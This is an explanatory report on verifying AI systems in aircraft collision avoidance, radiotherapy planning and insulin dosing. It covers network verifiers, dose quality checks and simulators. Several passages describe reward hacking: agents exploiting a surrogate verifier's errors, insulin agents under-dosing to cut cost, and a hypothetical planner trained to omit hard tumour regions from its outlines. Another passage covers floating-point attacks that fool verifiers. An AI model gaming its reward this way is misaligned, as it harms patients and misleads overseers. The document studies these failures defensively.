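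Reluplex also tracks the range of values each unit can take. In the toy network, if x is between 0.2 and 1, then u must be active and v inactive, so Reluplex doesn't need to try the alternatives. In the real networks, splitting on about 10% of the units often settled all the others. For the head-on property, the deepest branch averaged only 22 splits.

### Ten properties in 2017

The proofs took hours or days. The times below are totals for all the networks on which Reluplex finished:

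| Property | Networks | Result | Hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Distant, much slower intruder: "clear" scores below a set limit | 45 | 41 hold, 4 unfinished | 110 |
| 2. Same situation: "clear" never has the worst score | 36 | 1 holds, 35 fail | 23 |
| 3. Intruder ahead and approaching: never "clear" | 42 | All hold | 7.8 |
| 4. Intruder ahead, moving away more slowly: never "clear" | 42 | All hold | 3.5 |
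| 5. Near intruder approaching from the left: "strong right" | 1 | Holds | 5.4 |
| 6. Intruder far enough away: "clear" | 1 | Holds | 50 |
| 7. Large vertical separation: never a strong turn | 1 | Unfinished | – |
| 8. Large vertical separation after "weak left": "clear" or "weak left" | 1 | Fails | 11 |
| 9. Nearby intruder after "weak right": "strong left" | 1 | Holds | 28 |
| 10. Distant intruder: "clear" | 1 | Holds | 5.5 |

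The two properties that failed did so for different reasons. The counterexample to property 8 was a real fault, an input on which the network disagreed with the table. Simulations had already shown this kind of disagreement, and the team planned to retrain the network. For property 2, the team decided that the networks' behaviour was acceptable and the property was too strict, which made the 35 failures false fails. The networks tend strongly to repeat their previous advisory, so after advising a turn they may keep advising one even when the intruder is far away.

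### What the tools can do now

Researchers now compare these tools in an annual competition, VNN-COMP, which still includes the ACAS Xu networks. The competition checks properties 1 to 4 on all 45 networks and the other six on one network each, for a total of 186 checks, with a limit of 116 seconds per check. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) reports that three tools settled all 186, with 139 proofs and 47 counterexamples. Better methods and faster hardware have cut the time for property 6 from 50 hours with Reluplex to less than two minutes, and property 7, previously out of reach, can now be settled too.

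One of the three tools, Vibecheck, came second in the whole competition. Its developers made it in two months with Claude Code, mostly using the Opus 4.8 model.

Larger networks are harder to verify than the ACAS Xu networks, which have about 13,000 parameters each. On image classifiers with 2.5 to 3.8 million parameters, the best tool settled 80% of 200 checks of whether tiny changes to an image can change the network's answer. The organizers had removed the checks that a basic method could prove. On another set, chosen to include problems that a leading tool had failed to solve, the best result was 38 out of 60. The small language models that researchers trained on hospital tasks are far larger, with 8 billion parameters.

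The competition also has a test related to medicine. It uses two small networks that classify sentences, one of them trained on medical questions to chatbots. For each sentence, researchers generated reworded versions, converted them to lists of 30 numbers and drew a box around the results. The network must give every point in the box the same label. *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025) reports that the best tool settled all 1,080 checks and found counterexamples in 647. A counterexample is a point in the box, and it may not correspond to any sentence a patient could write. A proof for the box also doesn't cover rewordings that fall outside it.

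The tools can be wrong. In 2026 the organizers counted 94 incorrect results or missing counterexamples from NeuralSAT, which finished fourth, and one from the winner, α,β-CROWN. Another tool had 955 after a last-minute bug. Anyone can check a counterexample by running the network on it, but an answer of "holds" comes with no evidence to check. The organizers eventually want to require tools to produce proofs that a separate program can verify, as proof checkers do for ordinary software.

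### Proofs about real numbers, computers that round

Most of these tools analyze arithmetic on exact real numbers, but a computer rounds after each step. In the common 32-bit format, adding 1 to 100,000,000 gives 100,000,000, because the format keeps only about seven significant digits. Subtracting 100,000,000 then gives 0, whereas subtracting it before adding 1 gives 1.

Rounding can change an advisory when two scores are nearly equal. Suppose the system chooses the advisory with the lowest score, and a proof shows that the exact score for "clear of conflict" is always at least 0.00001 higher than the score for "strong left". If rounding can shift each score by 0.0001, the computer may still choose "clear of conflict" and give the aircraft the wrong advice, even though the proof is correct for the exact scores.

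Jia and Rinard (2020), in *Exploiting Verified Neural Networks via Floating Point Numerical Error*, showed that rounding errors can make a verifier's claims wrong in practice. They developed a method that efficiently finds inputs to a trained network that contradict a verifier's claim. They also built networks designed to make another type of verifier give wrong results. These deliberate attacks don't show how often rounding would matter in normal use, but a safety proof is supposed to cover rare inputs too.

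The verifier's arithmetic can also be inexact. Reluplex used rounded numbers because exact arithmetic is at least ten times slower. It measured the accumulated rounding error every 5,000 steps and corrected the error if it grew too large, but Katz and colleagues acknowledge that this does not guarantee a correct result.

Rounding has also caused trouble in the competition. In 2025 the organizers found that the same counterexample could violate a property on one machine but not on another. Since 2026 they have run every counterexample with the same software. If the network's output comes within 0.0001 of violating the property, the tool still gets its points, but the result does not count as evidence against another tool's proof.

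Jia and Rinard propose that verifiers model the rounding exactly or allow for the worst case. In the example above, a margin of more than 0.0002 between the two scores would be enough, since each can shift by at most 0.0001. Allowing for rounding seems practical for networks this small. PyRAT, a French tool, is designed to account for it when running on an ordinary processor. In 2025, on a machine without a graphics processor, it proved all 139 of the ACAS Xu properties that hold. The allowance also has to cover the computer on the aircraft, which may add numbers in a different order from the laboratory computer.

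### From one advisory to a whole encounter

Even with perfect arithmetic, the head-on property does little to prevent a collision. Two aircraft at the same altitude, 1,800 feet apart and flying at the lowest speeds the property covers, approach each other at 1,940 feet per second and meet in 0.93 seconds. In that time a strong turn moves the aircraft only about 22 feet sideways (½ × 980 × 0.0524 × 0.93², where 0.0524 is 3 degrees in radians), so whether they collide depends almost entirely on earlier advisories.

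The property also rules out only one of the five advisories, so a network that alternated between "strong left" and "strong right" would satisfy it even as the aircraft flew almost straight at the intruder.

A proof about the whole encounter has to account for how the aircraft move. In *Guaranteeing Safety for Neural Network-Based Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems* (2019), Julian and Kochenderfer combined network verification with reachability analysis, which works out every situation an encounter could lead to. This kind of analysis divides the possible positions and speeds into small regions and finds every advisory the network could give in each. It then calculates where the aircraft could be a moment later and repeats these steps. If none of the regions it reaches contains a collision, the system is safe under the assumptions of the analysis.

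Julian and Kochenderfer proved in this way that two notional research systems, VerticalCAS and HorizontalCAS, were safe. Their work showed that such proofs are possible but did not cover ACAS Xu itself.

Bak and Tran (2022), in *Neural Network Compression of ACAS Xu Early Prototype is Unsafe*, worked backwards from collisions to see whether an encounter could lead to one. To make this manageable, they analysed a close approximation of the system, with the aircraft's positions and speeds rounded to a grid. They found this close approximation unsafe, even though the networks had passed most of the checks on single advisories.

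*Generating Probabilistic Safety Guarantees for Neural Network Controllers* (2021) describes another way to cover whole encounters. Researchers train a second network to imitate the aircraft's motion, then verify the two networks together. Existing tools can handle this problem more easily, but the proof depends on how well the second network imitates a real aircraft.

Every whole-encounter analysis also makes assumptions about the sensors, the aircraft's response and the intruder. Bak and Tran assumed perfect sensors, instant and ideal turns, and an intruder that flies straight. They found that the system could fail even under these favourable assumptions, so it cannot be safe when intruders may also turn. A proof of safety under the same assumptions would not cover an intruder that turned towards the aircraft.

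## Radiotherapy plans recalculated by independent software

Radiotherapy treats cancer with radiation, usually X-rays that a machine aims at the tumour from several directions. A treatment plan specifies where the machine aims, how it shapes each beam and how much radiation it delivers. Software can calculate the dose a plan will give to any part of the body, a second program can repeat the calculation, and a physicist can measure the dose the machine delivers. Hospitals already had these checks before language models began to plan treatments.

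### From a scan to a plan

Planning starts with a CT scan. A doctor outlines the tumour on it, and the outline plus a safety margin becomes the target. Staff or software also outline the nearby organs. The doctor then prescribes a dose in gray (Gy), the unit of absorbed radiation. A head-and-neck tumour might get 70 Gy in 35 sessions of 2 Gy.

In intensity-modulated radiotherapy (IMRT), thin metal leaves slide in and out of the beam to shape it. A planner enters objectives, such as a maximum dose for the spinal cord, and an optimizer searches for the beams that come closest to meeting them. The planner looks at the resulting dose, changes the objectives and runs the optimizer again.

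Dose limits say how much radiation the target must get and how much each organ may get. Miao, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *RadOncGym*, use ten limits for head-and-neck plans, including these:

| Structure | Limit |
|---|---|
| Target with a 70 Gy prescription | At least 99% of it gets 66.5 Gy or more |
| Spinal cord | No more than 0.1 cm³ gets over 45 Gy |
| Brainstem | No more than 0.1 cm³ gets over 50 Gy |
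| Each parotid (saliva) gland | Average of 26 Gy or less |
| Larynx | Average of 45 Gy or less |

The spinal cord limit applies to the highest dose at any point in the cord, because damage at one point can paralyse everything below it. A saliva gland can lose some of its tissue and keep working, so its limit applies to the average dose.

A plan can face four separate checks:

| Check | What it compares | What it can miss |
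|---|---|---|
| Dose-volume limits | The calculated dose with the limit for each outlined structure | An error in the calculation |
| Independent recalculation | The planning software's dose with a second program's | A machine that doesn't deliver the plan correctly |
| Measurement before treatment | The dose in a detector or plastic block with the calculated dose | An error in how the software reads the patient's scan |
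| Mailed phantom | The dose in a dummy with the dose the hospital calculated for it | An error in one patient's plan |

Hospitals run the first three on individual patients' plans, while the phantom tests the hospital itself. An outside laboratory mails the hospital a dummy containing dosimeters (small devices that record dose). Staff scan it, plan a treatment and irradiate it as they would a patient, then return it to the laboratory, which reads the dosimeters. According to *Credentialing for participation in clinical trials*, every phantom of a given type has the same construction and dosimeters, so all hospitals face the same test.

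### The gamma test

Measured and calculated doses never match exactly, so physicists need a rule for how much difference to accept. Comparing the doses point by point is too strict where the dose falls steeply. At the edge of a target, it can drop by several per cent per millimetre, so misplacing a detector by 1 mm can look like a large dose error. The gamma test therefore accepts a measured point if the plan has a similar dose nearby.

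For a measured point m, the software looks at the calculated points c around it and finds the smallest value of this formula:

γ(m) = min over c of √[(distance from m to c / distance tolerance)² + (dose difference / dose tolerance)²]

The point passes if γ is 1 or less. Common tolerances are 3 mm and 3% of the highest dose.

Suppose the highest dose in a session is 2 Gy, so the dose tolerance is 0.06 Gy. A detector reads 1.90 Gy at a point where the planned dose is 2.00 Gy. For that point alone, γ would be 0.10/0.06, or 1.67, which fails. But 2 mm away the planned dose is 1.93 Gy, which gives √[(2/3)² + (0.03/0.06)²], or 0.83. The test takes the smallest value, so the point passes.

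A plan passes if enough of its points do. Mehrens, Taylor and colleagues (2020), in *Survey results of 3D‐CRT and IMRT quality assurance practice*, analysed answers from 1,455 treatment centres, mostly in the United States and Canada. Among those that gave their settings for measurements in a plane, 84% used a tolerance of 3% and 3 mm. Most required 90% or 95% of points to pass. With a 90% threshold, a plan can pass with one point in ten outside the tolerance, and the pass rate doesn't show whether those points are in muscle or in the spinal cord.

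### Language models as planners

Changing objectives and reading the resulting dose is repetitive work that suits an AI agent. Yang, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Zero-Shot Large Language Model Agents for Fully Automated Radiotherapy Treatment Planning*, connected GPT-4.1 to Eclipse, a commercial planning system, and had it plan treatments for 20 head-and-neck patients. The model had no example plans to copy. In each round:

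1. Eclipse optimizes the plan and calculates the dose.
2. The agent receives the dose to each structure, the doctor's limits, the results of earlier rounds and a penalty score that shows how far the plan is from each objective. A separate tool does the arithmetic.
3. The agent writes out its reasoning and proposes new objectives.

In one case, the agent tried to bring the highest dose to the jaw below 70 Gy by lowering the objective as far as 58 Gy. The dose stayed near 70 Gy while the penalty rose sharply, so the agent relaxed the objective to protect the dose to the tumour. Planning took less than five minutes.

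Yang and colleagues compared the agent's plans with the ones doctors had approved for the same patients. The averages were:

| Measure | Clinical plans | Agent's plans |
|---|---|---|
| Highest dose anywhere | 76.2 Gy | 74.5 Gy |
| Spinal cord with 5 mm margin, highest dose | 44.9 Gy | 44.5 Gy |
| Brainstem, highest dose | 22.1 Gy | 24.6 Gy |
| Jaw, highest dose | 72.1 Gy | 70.9 Gy |
| Left parotid gland, median dose | 22.7 Gy | 19.2 Gy |
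| Larynx, median dose | 33.2 Gy | 29.4 Gy |
| Conformity index, high-dose target | 1.39 | 1.18 |

The agent did as well as the human planners on most measures and better on several, though its plans gave the brainstem slightly more radiation. Part of its advantage on the parotid glands reflects different priorities, because doctors sometimes set no numerical dose goal for a gland that overlapped the target, and planners concentrated on other organs.

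The conformity index is the volume that gets the full prescribed dose divided by the target's volume. A value near 1 is good, but the index compares only sizes, so a plan that gave the full dose to a region of the right size in the wrong place would also score 1.

The agent needed instructions about the optimizer. Eclipse penalizes the square of any excess dose, so a planner usually has to set an objective lower than the dose they want. Without such instructions, the average maximum dose to the cord and its margin rose from 44.5 to 48.9 Gy.

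All the agent's feedback came from the dose-volume check and the optimizer's penalty score, both of which depend on Eclipse's own dose calculation. Yang and colleagues report no independent recalculation or measurement of the plans. They also reused the outlines from the clinical plans, so the agent never had to find the tumour.

Other teams have had similar results. *Applications of Large Language Models in Radiation Oncology* (Ding, Holmes and colleagues, 2026) describes a study of 35 cervical cancer cases in which two language models averaged 10 and 16 minutes per plan. The models' plans fitted the target better than manual plans and spared most organs about equally well.

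### RadOncGym and its quick estimate

In RadOncGym, the test environment that Miao and colleagues built, the agent starts from a dose that another AI predicted from the patient's anatomy. An optimizer must turn this prediction into a physically possible plan. The agent sets 12 weights, each between 0.25 and 4, which determine how much priority the optimizer gives to goals such as covering the target or sparing the larynx.

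A full optimization takes several minutes, so a trained predictor first quickly estimates how much the new weights would improve the plan. Miao and colleagues call the predictor a "surrogate verifier". In the main test the agent had up to 16 turns and three full optimizations.

The score is the average amount by which a plan misses its limits, so lower is better. If the spinal cord is 2 Gy over, one parotid gland is 4 Gy over and the plan meets the other eight limits, the score is (2 + 4)/10, or 0.6 Gy.

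The test used 60 patients with ten predicted doses each, for 600 cases. The table shows how much each method lowered the score, compared with leaving all the weights at 1:

| Method | Full optimizations | Improvement | Minutes per case |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 3 | 0.61 Gy | 27 |
| Best conventional search with 16 turns | 3 | 0.24 Gy | 22 |
| Best conventional search with 16 turns | 16 | 0.65 Gy | 123 |
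| GPT-5.6 Sol | 16 | 0.69 Gy | 136 |

The agent's main advantage was speed. Conventional search did almost as well when it could make a larger number of quick estimates. One method improved the score by 0.48 Gy in 38 minutes, using 61 estimates and three full optimizations.

The quick estimate was less accurate on plans that agents proposed, with an average error of 0.36 Gy, compared with 0.22 Gy on the patients that the team used to select the predictor. An agent that relied on the estimate alone might learn to exploit its errors, which would be reward hacking. RadOncGym limits this risk by choosing the final plan only from those that went through a full optimization.

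The score also penalizes every gray over a limit equally, although paralysis from a damaged spinal cord is far worse than a dry mouth from damaged parotid glands. GPT-5.6 Sol ended with a lower weight for sparing the spinal cord than it started with in 74% of cases, and with a higher weight for each parotid gland in about two-thirds. This doesn't prove that the cord got more radiation, but a score for clinical use should penalize excess dose to the cord more heavily.

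GPT-5.6 Sol's plans met every applicable limit in 20.5% of cases, compared with 15% (nine of 60) for the expert plans for the same patients. A verifier that rejected every plan with a missed limit would have rejected 85% of the expert plans. When a tumour touches a saliva gland, no plan can fully treat the tumour and spare the gland, so a doctor has to decide which limit to give up.

Miao and colleagues note that their setup does not include recalculation by a clinical planning system or the usual quality checks, and that their results are not evidence of benefit to patients. In both projects, the agent received feedback based only on dose limits, so other checks would have to catch any error in the dose itself.

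### Failed measurements that changed little

*A six‐year review of more than 13,000 patient‐specific IMRT QA results* (Pulliam, Followill and colleagues, 2014) covers 13,003 plans that staff at MD Anderson Cancer Center in Texas checked between 2005 and 2011. Staff measured the dose at one point and required it to be within 3% of the calculated dose. They also exposed a sheet of film and ran the gamma test with tolerances of 5% and 3 mm.

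The point measurement failed for 301 plans (2.3%) and the film for 95 (0.7%). Only five plans failed both. The true number of point failures was somewhat higher, because staff usually repeated a reading just outside the tolerance and recorded only the second one if it passed.

These failures rarely changed a treatment. Of the 301 plans, 191 later passed at a different point, and the hospital used them unchanged. Pulliam and colleagues found only three cases in which staff made a new plan. Staff remeasured four of the 95 plans that failed on film, and delivered all 95 unchanged.

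Staff had some reason to distrust the alarms. Problems with the film processor caused most of the film failures in the first two years, and the planning software had known weaknesses with some spine and chest treatments. But a check gives little protection if staff expect it to be wrong, as with the medication warnings that doctors override. In the survey by Mehrens and colleagues, 90% of centres said they respond to a failure by repeating the measurement. Most would also make a new plan if necessary, but 30% listed changing the pass criteria for that case as an option, and 17% listed recording the failure and treating the patient anyway.

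The hospital's records can't show how many bad plans passed, because nobody knew which plans were bad.

### Plans with deliberate errors

Wegener, Abu Rashed and colleagues (2023), in *Sensitivity and specificity of secondary dose calculation*, avoided this problem by creating the errors themselves. They took 30 head-and-neck plans and made 30 faulty versions. Some used the wrong tissue density or left out part of the body, while others used the wrong beam or a flawed description of the machine. Each error changed at least one important dose by 2% or more.

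The team recalculated all 60 plans with a second program, RadCalc, and compared its doses with the original ones using the gamma test and the largest difference in target dose. They also tested measurements made with a cylinder of detectors.

| Check | Faulty plans missed | Good plans flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Recalculation, gamma test | 16 of 30 | 1 of 30 |
| Recalculation, target doses | 4 of 30 | 9 of 30 |
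| Measurement, gamma test | 7 of 30 | 9 of 30 |

Comparing target doses caught 87% of the faulty plans, while the gamma test on the same recalculation caught 47%. The team chose each pass mark to suit these 60 plans, so the checks would probably do a little worse on others. With real patients, most alarms would be false. If one plan in 100 were faulty, about 97% of the plans flagged by the target-dose check would be fine.

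Measurement missed many of the density errors because the physicist copies the plan onto a model of the detector, which leaves out the patient's anatomy. In one additional test, a faulty plan narrowly passed the measurement, but recalculation on the patient's scan showed that a target dose was wrong by up to 46%.

Recalculation cannot detect when a machine's leaves stick or move too slowly. Wegener and colleagues left out machine errors of this kind, so their comparison does not cover the faults that measurement is best suited to find. They recommend combining recalculation with measurement.

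*Treatment plan prescreening for patient-specific quality assurance measurements* (Xu, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) proposes recalculating every plan and measuring only the doubtful ones. Of 207 plans, 14 had failed measurement. With a pass mark chosen to catch all 14, recalculation cleared 72% of the rest. During a one-month trial, it flagged 33 of 110 plans, including the only one that failed measurement. This would save machine time, but the results show only that recalculation can predict the measurement, which is less useful if the measurement itself misses bad plans.

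### Local checks against the mailed phantom

*Institutional Patient-specific IMRT QA Does Not Predict Unacceptable Plan Delivery* (Kry and colleagues, 2014) tested this by using a mailed head-and-neck phantom as the standard and comparing 855 irradiations of it with each hospital's own measurement of the same plan. The hospitals' measurements flagged only 2% to 18% of the plans that failed on the phantom, depending on how the researchers interpreted the results. No change to the pass mark made any of the devices good at both catching failures and passing good plans.

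*Independent recalculation outperforms traditional measurement* (2019) reports that, across 339 phantom results, recalculation was 12 times as sensitive to failures as the hospitals' measurements. Even if recalculation caught every failure, the measurements would have caught only about 8%. Neither method was good at finding smaller errors.

The laboratory that runs the phantom programme did these recalculations with its own reference descriptions of the treatment machines. A hospital's second program may be less independent. *Commissioning of the Mobius3D independent dose verification system for TomoTherapy* notes that planning and checking software generally need the same measured data, so a mistake in those data can end up in both.

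### A flawed beam model

Many phantom failures come from the beam model, the planning software's description of how the machine produces and shapes its beam. Koger, Price and colleagues (2020), in *Impact of the MLC leaf‐tip model in a commercial TPS*, describe such a failure at their own hospital. Their new planning system had passed every test that professional guidelines recommend, but when they irradiated the mailed phantom, they failed. Measured doses at four points differed from the calculated ones by 4% to 9%, against a limit of 7%.

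The failure led the team to look at how the software represents the ends of the metal leaves. The ends let some radiation through, so the software uses a setting called the leaf-tip offset to shift each leaf slightly from its nominal position. A 1 mm error is 1% of the width of a 100 mm opening, which is easy to overlook when testing simple, wide beams. IMRT uses many narrow openings, and the same error is 10% of the width of a 10 mm opening. In the team's calculations, a 1 mm change in the offset altered the dose by up to 10% in the target and 15% in the spinal cord.

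The hospital's usual measurements would probably not have caught this. Koger and colleagues tested how well a detector array could distinguish the correct beam model from flawed ones, on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. The array scored 0.54 for models that changed the dose by about 7% on average, and 0.94 for models that changed it by an average of 11%. A small leaf error mostly moves the edges of the dose, where the gamma test allows differences of a few millimetres. The phantom's dosimeters record the dose at fixed points, so a shifted edge shows up as a wrong dose.

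A passing phantom does not guarantee a good beam model either, because the 7% tolerance is fairly loose. Mehrens and colleagues cite research that found calculation errors in 68% of failing phantoms and 17% of passing ones. They also cite a pass rate of 81.6% for head-and-neck phantoms between 2001 and 2011. If both sets of figures applied to the same 100 irradiations, about 14 would pass despite a calculation error, and about 13 would fail with one.

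*Trends and Challenges* reports newer results for proton therapy, which uses protons instead of X-rays. It covers 402 irradiations at 57 centres from 2009 to 2024, including repeat attempts. The pass rate was 91% for head-and-neck phantoms, 63% for lung and 57% for liver. Lungs and livers move as a patient breathes, which makes them harder to treat accurately. These rates are not directly comparable with the earlier X-ray results.

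### When the tumour outline is wrong

None of the checks so far tests whether the outlines are correct. Suppose a man has a 50 cm³ tumour in his throat, and the doctor's outline leaves out 5 cm³ that extends towards his left parotid gland, beyond the safety margin. The optimizer keeps the dose low near the gland, so the missed part gets only 40 Gy instead of the prescribed 70 Gy.

| Check | Result | Verdict |
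|---|---|---|
| Target limit | 99% of the outlined target gets at least 67 Gy (limit 66.5) | Pass |
| Parotid limit | Average of 24 Gy (limit 26) | Pass |
| Recalculation | 66.8 Gy against 67 Gy for the target | Pass |
| Measurement | 98% of points pass the gamma test | Pass |
| Hospital's last phantom test | All doses within 7% | Pass |

All the calculations are correct, but a tenth of the tumour gets little more than half the prescribed dose. With the right outline, the plan would have badly failed the target limit, because the minimum dose to 99% of the tumour is only 40 Gy.

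The mistake makes the plan look better, because a smaller target makes it easier to spare the gland. If an agent drew the outlines as well as planning the dose, and were rewarded for meeting the dose limits, training would favour outlines that left out the difficult parts of tumours. The agents in the studies by Yang and Miao could not change the outlines, so their training could not have this effect.

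People do most of the checking of tumour outlines. The treating doctor draws or approves the outline, and in many hospitals colleagues review it at a regular meeting. Clinical trials may add an outside review. *Quality Assurance for Clinical Trials* (Ibbott, Haworth and Followill, 2013) explains that hospitals submit plans so that reviewers can confirm the plans follow the trial's rules, which include a section on target volumes. It cites a head-and-neck cancer trial in which departures from the rules affected the results more than the drug under test did.

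Researchers have not firmly established how often these reviews catch a wrong outline. The studies by Pulliam, Wegener and Kry all tested checks on dose. A hospital could measure this by adding altered outlines to its review meetings and counting how many the doctors notice, much as Wegener and colleagues did with faulty plans.

Software could also draw a second outline and flag large differences. Ding and colleagues explain that this is harder for tumours than for organs, because the right outline depends on the cancer's stage, earlier surgery and other facts that the scan may not show. One system, LLMSeg, therefore uses clinical notes as well as the scan. On breast cancer patients from two other datasets, its outlines scored 0.82 and 0.84 for overlap with the reference outlines, where 1 is a perfect match. The same program without the notes scored 0.73 and 0.44.

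The outline in the example would score 2 × 45/(50 + 45), or 0.95, against the true tumour. LLMSeg usually scores much lower, so a program of similar accuracy could not reliably distinguish a missing tenth of the tumour from its own normal error.

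## Insulin dosing tested on virtual patients and past records

A verifier can't judge most insulin doses one at a time, because insulin keeps working for hours. A dose that looks sensible at noon can leave someone with dangerously low blood sugar at three. Researchers therefore judge a dosing algorithm by what happens over days of treatment, using either virtual patients or old hospital records. Most of these algorithms are small neural networks rather than language models. Many are trained with reinforcement learning, where the reward is a program's score of the patient's blood sugar.

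### The UVA/Padova simulator

The best-known virtual patients come from the UVA/Padova simulator, named after the universities of Virginia and Padua. Its equations describe how food and insulin change blood sugar in people with type 1 diabetes, whose bodies make little or no insulin. The simulator has 300 virtual patients, each with their own insulin sensitivity, sugar stores and rate of stomach emptying, according to *The impact of temporal resampling on the safety of clinical reinforcement learning* (Frost, Vaidya and Harris, 2026). Frost and colleagues used a public version with 30 patients, split equally among adults, adolescents and children.

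During a test, the virtual patient eats, the algorithm receives a blood sugar reading and picks a dose, and the equations calculate the patient's blood sugar a few minutes later. This loop repeats for days or weeks of simulated time.

The FDA accepts the simulator as a substitute for the animal studies that would otherwise come before a human trial, including for algorithms that run a pump automatically. Researchers often shorten this to "FDA-approved", which can mislead. A good result in the simulator can help an algorithm get to a human trial, but it does not show that the algorithm is ready for patients.

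Researchers usually report the share of time that blood sugar stays between 70 and 180 mg/dL, called time in range, and the share of time it is below 70. Liu, Zhang and Zhou (2025), in *Integrating Neural Differential Forecasting with Safe Reinforcement Learning for Blood Glucose Regulation*, show why both matter. They compared their own controller, TSODE, with simpler ones on virtual adults:

| Controller | Time in range | Time below 70 | Average blood sugar |
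|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed doses at meals | 15.0% | 0% | 212 mg/dL |
| Standard engineering controller (PID) | 77.6% | 21.8% | 99 mg/dL |
| TSODE | 83.8% | 8.8% | 124 mg/dL |

The PID controller's time in range looks respectable, but its patients spent more than five hours a day with low blood sugar. TSODE did better on both measures. Even so, 8.8% is about two hours a day, and international guidelines recommend less than 4%. (The paper's abstract gives TSODE a time in range of 87.9%, but its conclusion agrees with the table.)

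### An agent that saved money on insulin

The score is also the reward in training, so an agent can exploit whatever the score leaves out. Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (2022) demonstrated this early on in *The Effects of Reward Misspecification*, using a version of this simulator. Every five minutes, their agent received the last four hours of readings and doses and chose a new dose. They rewarded it for keeping the patient's health risk low but judged it by the expected cost of treatment, which included insulin and hospital visits.

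Larger networks reduced the risk of low blood sugar but gave more insulin, and the total cost rose. Pan and colleagues priced an emergency visit at $1,350 and a unit of insulin at $0.32, so one avoided visit would pay for about 4,200 units. The larger networks must have used more extra insulin than that for each visit they prevented. A patient who struggles to pay for insulin might consider this a failure, but many doctors would prefer the lower risk.

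Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024), in *Correlated Proxies*, swapped the two goals by rewarding an agent for spending little on insulin and judging it by a standard measure of health risk. The agent saved money by giving too little insulin, and the patient's blood sugar went far outside the healthy range.

Laidlaw and colleagues then tried to prevent this without changing the reward. They started from a network that imitated a conventional controller and penalized the agent for departing from its behaviour. In the table, health scores are in thousands, and scores closer to zero are better.

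| Training | Health score |
|---|---|
| Starting controller | −72.6 |
| Reward for low cost | −599.0 |
| Low cost, with a penalty for choosing different doses | −73.4 |
| Low cost, with a penalty for reaching different situations | −47.6 |
| Reward for health itself | −43.4 |

Comparing doses worked poorly because small differences add up. An agent that gives slightly less insulin every five minutes looks much like the starting controller at each step, but after a day the patient's blood sugar is very different. The more successful penalty compares how often the agent and the starting controller reach each combination of patient state and dose. It grows with a quantity called the chi-squared divergence:

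χ² = sum of (new share of time)² / (old share of time) − 1

In a simplified example, blood sugar is either "in range" or "high", and the starting controller keeps a patient in range 90% of the time. For an agent that keeps the patient in range 85% of the time, χ² is 0.85²/0.9 + 0.15²/0.1 − 1, or about 0.028. For one that does so 50% of the time, it is about 1.78. The penalty is proportional to the square root of χ², so the second agent's penalty is eight times as large, and it would have to save a great deal on insulin to make up for it.

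The penalty has to be the right strength. At a tenth of the best strength the health score was −127.0, and at five times it was −113.3, both worse than the starting controller. Laidlaw and colleagues found the best strength by comparing health scores. Liu, Sun and Zheng (2026), in *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies*, point out that this is impossible if the true goal is unknown. Their method trains the agent for the worst case among all goals that would fit the reward about equally well on the starting controller's behaviour. Across several test environments, it had better worst-case results than the earlier method and did about as well on the true goal.

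Another approach is to correct the reward. In *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking*, Hatgis-Kessell, Bhamidipaty and Brunskill (2025) first train an agent on the reward for low cost. A judge then picks the better run from each pair of agent and reference controller runs, and a network learns a correction to add to the reward. They repeat the process with the corrected reward. The resulting agents did better than the reference controller and than agents trained with any rival method, including the penalty on different situations.

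The judge was a program that chose runs according to the true health score, with some random error. Clinicians would find this harder, because each run covers 20 days in 5,760 five-minute steps, and two doctors might disagree about which of two runs is better. The corrected reward was also flawed, since training on it for longer eventually made the patient's health worse again.

For insulin, a simpler remedy is to reward health directly. Blood sugar is easy to measure, and the agent rewarded for health scored better than any version that Laidlaw and colleagues trained on cost. The repairs are more useful when nobody can score the goal directly or when the designer has not noticed what the reward leaves out.

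### Safe on one patient, unsafe on others

Even an agent with the right goal may learn doses that suit only the patients it trained on. *Safety Generalization Under Distribution Shift in Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Kwon, Lamp and Feng, 2026) tested eight algorithms designed to respect safety limits. During training, each action receives a reward and a separate penalty, which here includes the risk of high or low blood sugar. The algorithms maximize the average reward while keeping the average total penalty under a limit.

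That limit applies only to patients like the one used in training. If one unit of insulin lowers that patient's blood sugar by 30 mg/dL, two units safely lower it from 160 to 100. In someone twice as sensitive to insulin, the same dose lowers it to 40, which is a medical emergency.

Kwon and colleagues wrote their own simulator, which is not the one the FDA accepted. It builds on the UVA/Padova equations and adds type 2 diabetes, in which the body still makes some insulin but responds to it poorly. Their agents recommend insulin doses and meals, and the virtual patient might not follow the advice. Each agent trained on a single patient in one-day episodes, then treated nine others for seven days each.

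The researchers wanted a time in range above 80% and a risk index below 5. The index is calculated from blood sugar G in mg/dL and averaged over the run:

risk = 10 × [1.509 × (ln(G)^1.084 − 5.381)]²

The blood glucose risk score is close to zero at 112 mg/dL, about 7.7 at both 70 and 180, and about 22 at both 50 and 250. A reading 20 mg/dL below the healthy range therefore counts as much as one 70 mg/dL above it.

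Seven of the eight algorithms met both targets on the training patients, but all seven missed both on the new ones. Their time in range fell by 8 to 13 percentage points, or two to three hours a day. FOCOPS, for example, went from 88.1% to 75.4%, and its risk index rose from 3.5 to 6.3. The eighth algorithm, PCPO, kept patients in range less than 40% of the time in both tests.

Training on one patient makes such failures likely. Kwon and colleagues did this to reflect how little data developers may have about the people who will use a device. An algorithm trained on hundreds of virtual patients might lose less, but their experiment does not show how much less.

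### A filter that forecasts the effect of a dose

Kwon and colleagues also tested a filter that checks an agent's recommendations while it is treating a patient. The filter does not retrain the agent. What it does depends on the patient's current blood sugar:

| Current blood sugar | What the filter does |
|---|---|
| Below 60 mg/dL | Blocks all insulin and gives fast-acting carbohydrate, such as 15 grams |
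| From 60 to just under 80 | Makes no forecast and leaves the decision to the agent |
| 80 or above | Forecasts the effect of likely doses and discourages dangerous ones |

The filter pairs each dose the agent is most likely to choose with every possible meal size. A neural network then predicts the patient's blood sugar up to two hours ahead. The network has learned several typical patterns of response and blends them to fit the patient's recent readings. This gives the filter information about a new patient that the agent lacks.

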